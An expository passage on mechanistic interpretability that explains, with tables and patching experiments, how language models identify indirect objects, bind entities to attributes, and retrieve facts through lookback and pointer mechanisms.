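To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes a head's output only on its direct route to one chosen component, such as the model's output or the query of another head. Ordinary patching changes a state for every later component that reads it. Their source prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and nothing marked one as the answer. If patching a head's route to the output narrows the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", the head was helping directly. They started with the heads that feed the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back through the model.

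| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
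| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal |
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Allow the induction heads to find "went" |

The three name-mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check what these heads move, the researchers passed names through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. So these heads copy the name they attend to, as a reader of the attention map would assume. McDougall and colleagues later explained one of the two negative name-mover heads as copy suppression.

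The induction heads act at the second "John", not at the final token. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as the textbook description predicts. When Wang and colleagues tested these heads on repeated random tokens, the heads matched prefixes and copied like any other induction heads. In this circuit, though, they indicate the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the final token, where it keeps the name-mover heads from attending to that position.

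Patching supports this account. The researchers replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences in which the first "John" was in a different position. This reduced the gap between the names by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The researchers did not work out how the induction heads' weights produce the signal.

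Induction heads help to produce the answer in this sentence, but the final token's attention to "Mary" does not come from one. The final token also attends to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51 across the S-inhibition heads. This attention helps the model rule out "John", although someone who saw only that cell of the attention map might expect "John" to be the answer.

If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeated the correct answer, Mary. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the error rate was 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

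The circuit contains 26 heads and on its own preserves 87 percent of the full model's gap between the two names, but it is incomplete. When the researchers removed all three name-mover heads from the model, the gap fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. The researchers then searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the resulting gaps in the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, compared with a normal gap of 3.56. The account also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model can't do the task without them.

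### Binding a city to a person

GPT-2 Small can find "Mary" by elimination, without representing who did what. But when a prompt describes several people and their cities, the model has to keep track of which city belongs to which person, a process researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The answer, Bangkok, isn't in the prompt, so the model has to connect Bob to Thailand using the prompt and get the capital from its weights.

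They proposed that the model adds a label to each name and a matching label to the country that goes with it. For the *k*-th pair, with person *e* and country *a*, the states at the two positions are

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where *f* represents the word and *b* is the label, which they call a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

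The labels can't be read off directly, but the difference between two of them can be estimated. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states of second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first countries. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, counting from zero. Adding this difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand swaps their labels without changing the countries themselves. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original prompt:

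| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With only two countries to choose from, a damaged state should give scores near 0.5. A score of 0.00 means the model connected the person to the wrong country every time. Swapping both sets of labels restores the original matches, and the model answers correctly again. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length, which had almost no effect.

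Changing the position information of names and countries that the model had already labelled hardly affected its answers, even when the positions of the two names were swapped. So the model looks up the label rather than the place in the text, although the labels follow the order of the pairs.

Labels from one task often work in another. In a version of the task with three people, erasing the labels reduced accuracy to about chance. Substituting labels from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, and labels from a prompt that lists all the people before any of the countries raised it to 0.87. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and it worked more reliably in larger models. They also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds facts in a different way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

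This explains why a head might attend to "Thailand" rather than "France" when nothing in the two words favours either. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads compare the labels, but they did not identify which heads. An attention map would show the bright cell under "Thailand" but not the label that caused it.

A position can also hold information that the model doesn't use. *Slot Machines* (2026) uses prompts that give several characters one trait each. Each character's tokens hold information about that character and the one before. The researchers patched in states from a prompt in which two characters had exchanged names. The answer changed when they patched those characters' own tokens, but not when they patched the later tokens that also held the information. A researcher who only decoded the states could easily have concluded that the model uses both.

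### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the information to the final token. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. A question follows about what one of them believes a container holds, and the prompt ends with a colon. The right answer is "unknown" if that character could not know.

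They propose that the model answers by a process they call a lookback, which has four parts:

- The source is a piece of reference information at an early token.
- The address is a copy of it at the token where the model will later look.
- The payload is the information stored beside the address.
- The pointer is another copy of the source, at the token that does the looking.

The query contains the pointer, and the key at an earlier token contains the address. Because the two match, the head attends to that token, and the head's OV circuit copies the payload from it.

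The model does this twice to answer the question about Carla's cup. The reference information is the order of mention. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer, at the final colon | Second character, second object | Second drink |
| Address, at "coffee" | Second character, second object | Second drink |
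| Payload, at "coffee" | Second drink | The word "coffee" |

The final token uses the result of one lookup to make another, as in the small models' sequential query mechanism, but here both lookups go to the same word. In the attention maps, the final colon's row could show a bright cell under "coffee" in two different layers. The head in the earlier layer would be fetching only an order number.

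### Tests on 80 stories

Prakash and colleagues tested this account on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment. For the answer lookback, the source story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They replaced the state at the original story's final colon with the corresponding state from the source story, one layer at a time.

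| Layers | Answer after the swap | What the colon's state carries |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The answer |

The model consistently answered "beer," which is wrong for both stories. After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model fetches the word between layers 52 and 56, when the final token already holds a pointer to the right drink. Like the multiple-choice head that Luger and colleagues examined with QK attributions, the head that does this retrieves content the model has already selected.

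To find the address, the researchers swapped the order of the two sentences in a story but kept the same drinks. They then copied the states at "beer" and "coffee" from the reordered story to the same words in the original. Each drink kept its name but received the other's order information. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model answered with the other drink.

One test checked whether the address and pointer come from the same source. The researchers patched the characters and objects in the story so that their order information changed. According to the lookback account, the address and pointer should then change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it usually did. When the researchers held the drinks' states fixed, only the pointer could change, so it matched the wrong drink and the answer switched. This switch occurred with patches between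 layers 20 and 34.

Prakash and colleagues found a similar pattern when a story adds that Bob can see Carla's actions, which changes what he knows about her cup. Patching that sentence alone changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question alone changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were patched. A lookback would explain this, because patching just one would leave the address and pointer mismatched. The researchers aren't sure what the payload is in this case.

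Repeating the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct revealed the same mechanism. Qwen also showed the same pattern with three characters instead of two, in stories where nobody sees anyone else.

### How far lookbacks differ from induction

Prakash and colleagues state that a lookback "differs fundamentally" from an induction head. In induction, information from the first occurrence of a word goes only to the token after it. In a lookback, the model copies the information to the token that does the looking as well. Induction fits the same scheme, however:

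| | Induction in "Russ Hay … Russ" | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Address | "Came after Russ", at "Hay" | "Second drink", at "coffee" |
| Pointer | The second "Russ" | "Second drink", at the colon |
| Payload | "Hay" | "coffee" |

The repeated word in the prompt supplies an induction head's pointer, but earlier layers have to construct the pointer for a lookback. Once the pointer is in place, both mechanisms work the same way.

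Even the difference in copying isn't absolute. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 for the alternative circuit, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first "Russ" to the second, the token that attends back. The word "fundamentally" therefore seems too strong, and induction is better understood as a simple relative of the lookback.

An induction head depends on the current token repeating or resembling an earlier one, whereas a lookback can start from an unrelated token, such as a colon when the fact is about coffee. A prefix-matching score could therefore miss the heads that perform lookbacks. Prakash and colleagues identified heads in later layers whose query weights align with the pointer, but they did not test these heads on repeated random tokens, so some of them may also be induction heads.

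### Retrieval by position, by name and by direct pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show in *Mixing Mechanisms* that order of mention looks more reliable than it is when there are only two characters, because each one is either first or last. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 facts. All nine models did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten.

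They distinguish three kinds of pointer that the final token might carry. A positional pointer gives the place of the fact in the list. A lexical pointer gives the name in the question, so that the model can search for what goes with it. A reflexive pointer refers directly to the answer's own token. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which each pointer leads to a different answer:

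- Target: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." The question is about Tim.
- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea." The question is about Ann.

They then moved the final token's state from the source to the target, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer.

| Pointer in the source state | Answer in the target prompt |
|---|---|
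| Positional: the second fact | Jam |
| Lexical: what goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive: the token "pie" | Pie |
| No effect | Tea |

"Pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the source prompt, so the state might already contain the answer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the target prompt. The model did not output "cod", which suggests that the state held a pointer that matched nothing in the target prompt. When they patched one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, it output "cod".

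A language model needs something like a reflexive pointer to answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" In "Ann loves pie", the position of "Ann" comes before "pie" and has no access to it, so it can't store "goes with pie" as an address. The position of "pie" can hold a pointer to "Ann" instead. When the question mentions pie again, the model retrieves that pointer, passes it to the final token and uses it to find "Ann".

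With 20 facts, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive pointer, and most of the rest were neighbours of the fact at the patched position. The positional signal seems to blur in the middle of the list, indicating a fact's rough position but not its exact one.

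Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula for the score of the *i*-th possible answer:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the facts that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single answer. The researchers fitted the weights to 70 percent of the data from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on data they had held back. A similarity of 1 means identical distributions. Each fact in this task linked a musician, a style of music and an instrument, and the columns show which of these the question asked for:

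| Formula | Musician (first) | Style (middle) | Instrument (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All answers equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The reflexive pointer matters most when the answer comes first in its fact, as the account of "Who loves pie?" predicts, and the lexical pointer matters most when the answer comes last.

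These figures come from tests in which the researchers patched the model's internal state so that the three pointers led to different answers. In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. The 20 percent figure is how often the model followed the positional pointer in the middle of a list when the pointers led to different answers. It doesn't mean that position alone would give the right answer to only 20 percent of ordinary questions. When the researchers made two of the pointers lead to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer.

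The result fits that of Prakash and colleagues. The question was about Carla in both their source and original stories, so with a lexical pointer the answer would have stayed "coffee". The switch to "beer" shows that position determined the answer, as we'd expect at the ends of a very short list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used attention knockouts to see how the pointers reach the final token. For questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?", they blocked attention from the final token to the word "medicine" in the question at layers 11 to 16. Accuracy fell from 98 to 37 percent, and to 8 percent when they also blocked attention to the following token. So a bright cell under a word in the question can matter a great deal, even though that word is not the answer or part of the stated facts.

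Most prompts were bare lists, but the researchers also put filler sentences between the facts. The pattern held at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first fact. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

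### What the choice of prompts and states leaves open

Prakash and colleagues patched only stories that the model answered correctly, which suits the aim of explaining how the model succeeds but leaves its errors unexplained. They also chose models that were good at the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95 percent of the questions right in stories where nobody sees anyone else, while the 8-billion-parameter version got 35 percent. The smaller model may use a faulty lookback or a different mechanism.

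The stories follow templates because a patching experiment needs pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one respect. Prakash and colleagues also tried some of their tests on BigToM, a more varied set of stories from other researchers. The pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the original results. But the model encoded the information in different directions of the residual stream, so a pointer direction found in one kind of story might not work in another. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

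To show that a pointer occupies only a small part of the vector, Prakash and colleagues trained a mask to select the directions whose replacement best produces the predicted answer. This search may find directions that can steer the model but aren't the ones it normally uses. The claim that the model stores the pointer and the answer in a small subspace therefore depends on the search having found the right directions. Swapping the whole vector gave the same layer ranges for both, so those ranges don't depend on the search.

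A swapped state might also change the model's answer just because its vector is unusually large or small. *Context Is King* (2026) checks for this using prompts that impose their own order on a set of items and require the model to give the next one. Replacing one item's state with another's made the model give the new item's successor, and vector size alone did not explain the change.

A token may carry information even if patching it alone has no effect. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tracks a pointer in a model that processes images and text. The pointer is at a word for a shape around layer 20 and at a later colon in layers 23 to 29, where patching it works in up to 78.6 percent of cases. Patching any single token between the word and the colon changes nothing, because the information travels through several tokens at once.

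The details can also vary between models. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses path patching to trace how models track objects in boxes. One group of heads in the circuit is active in some models but not in Gemma-9B. In that model, other heads may carry the information, or it may already be at the position where it is used.

### A patching test for the Russ prompt

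The questions in the list and story experiments each concern a single stated fact. Feng and Steinhardt's questions need two, but the second comes from the model's weights. A similar experiment could show whether a large model joins two facts from the prompt at the final token. It might use these chains, with the same question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse:

| Prompt | Russ's spouse | Dan's spouse | Answer |
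|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Hay, born in Showing | Kim, born in Bristol | Showing |
| Source | Kim, born in Dover | Hay, born in Leeds | Dover |

If the final token carries the name "Kim" at some layer, moving its state into the target prompt should produce "Bristol", which is wrong for both prompts. If the model queries the facts sequentially by name, swaps at early layers would produce "Showing", followed by "Bristol" and then "Dover" at later layers. A model that joins the facts at an earlier token could switch from "Showing" to "Dover" without producing "Bristol".

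However, a model that refers to Kim by order would also skip "Bristol". If Russ's facts come first in both prompts, the final token might carry "the first spouse", which is Kim in the source prompt but Hay in the target prompt. The experiment would therefore need more couples in different orders, so that the name and the position lead to different cities.
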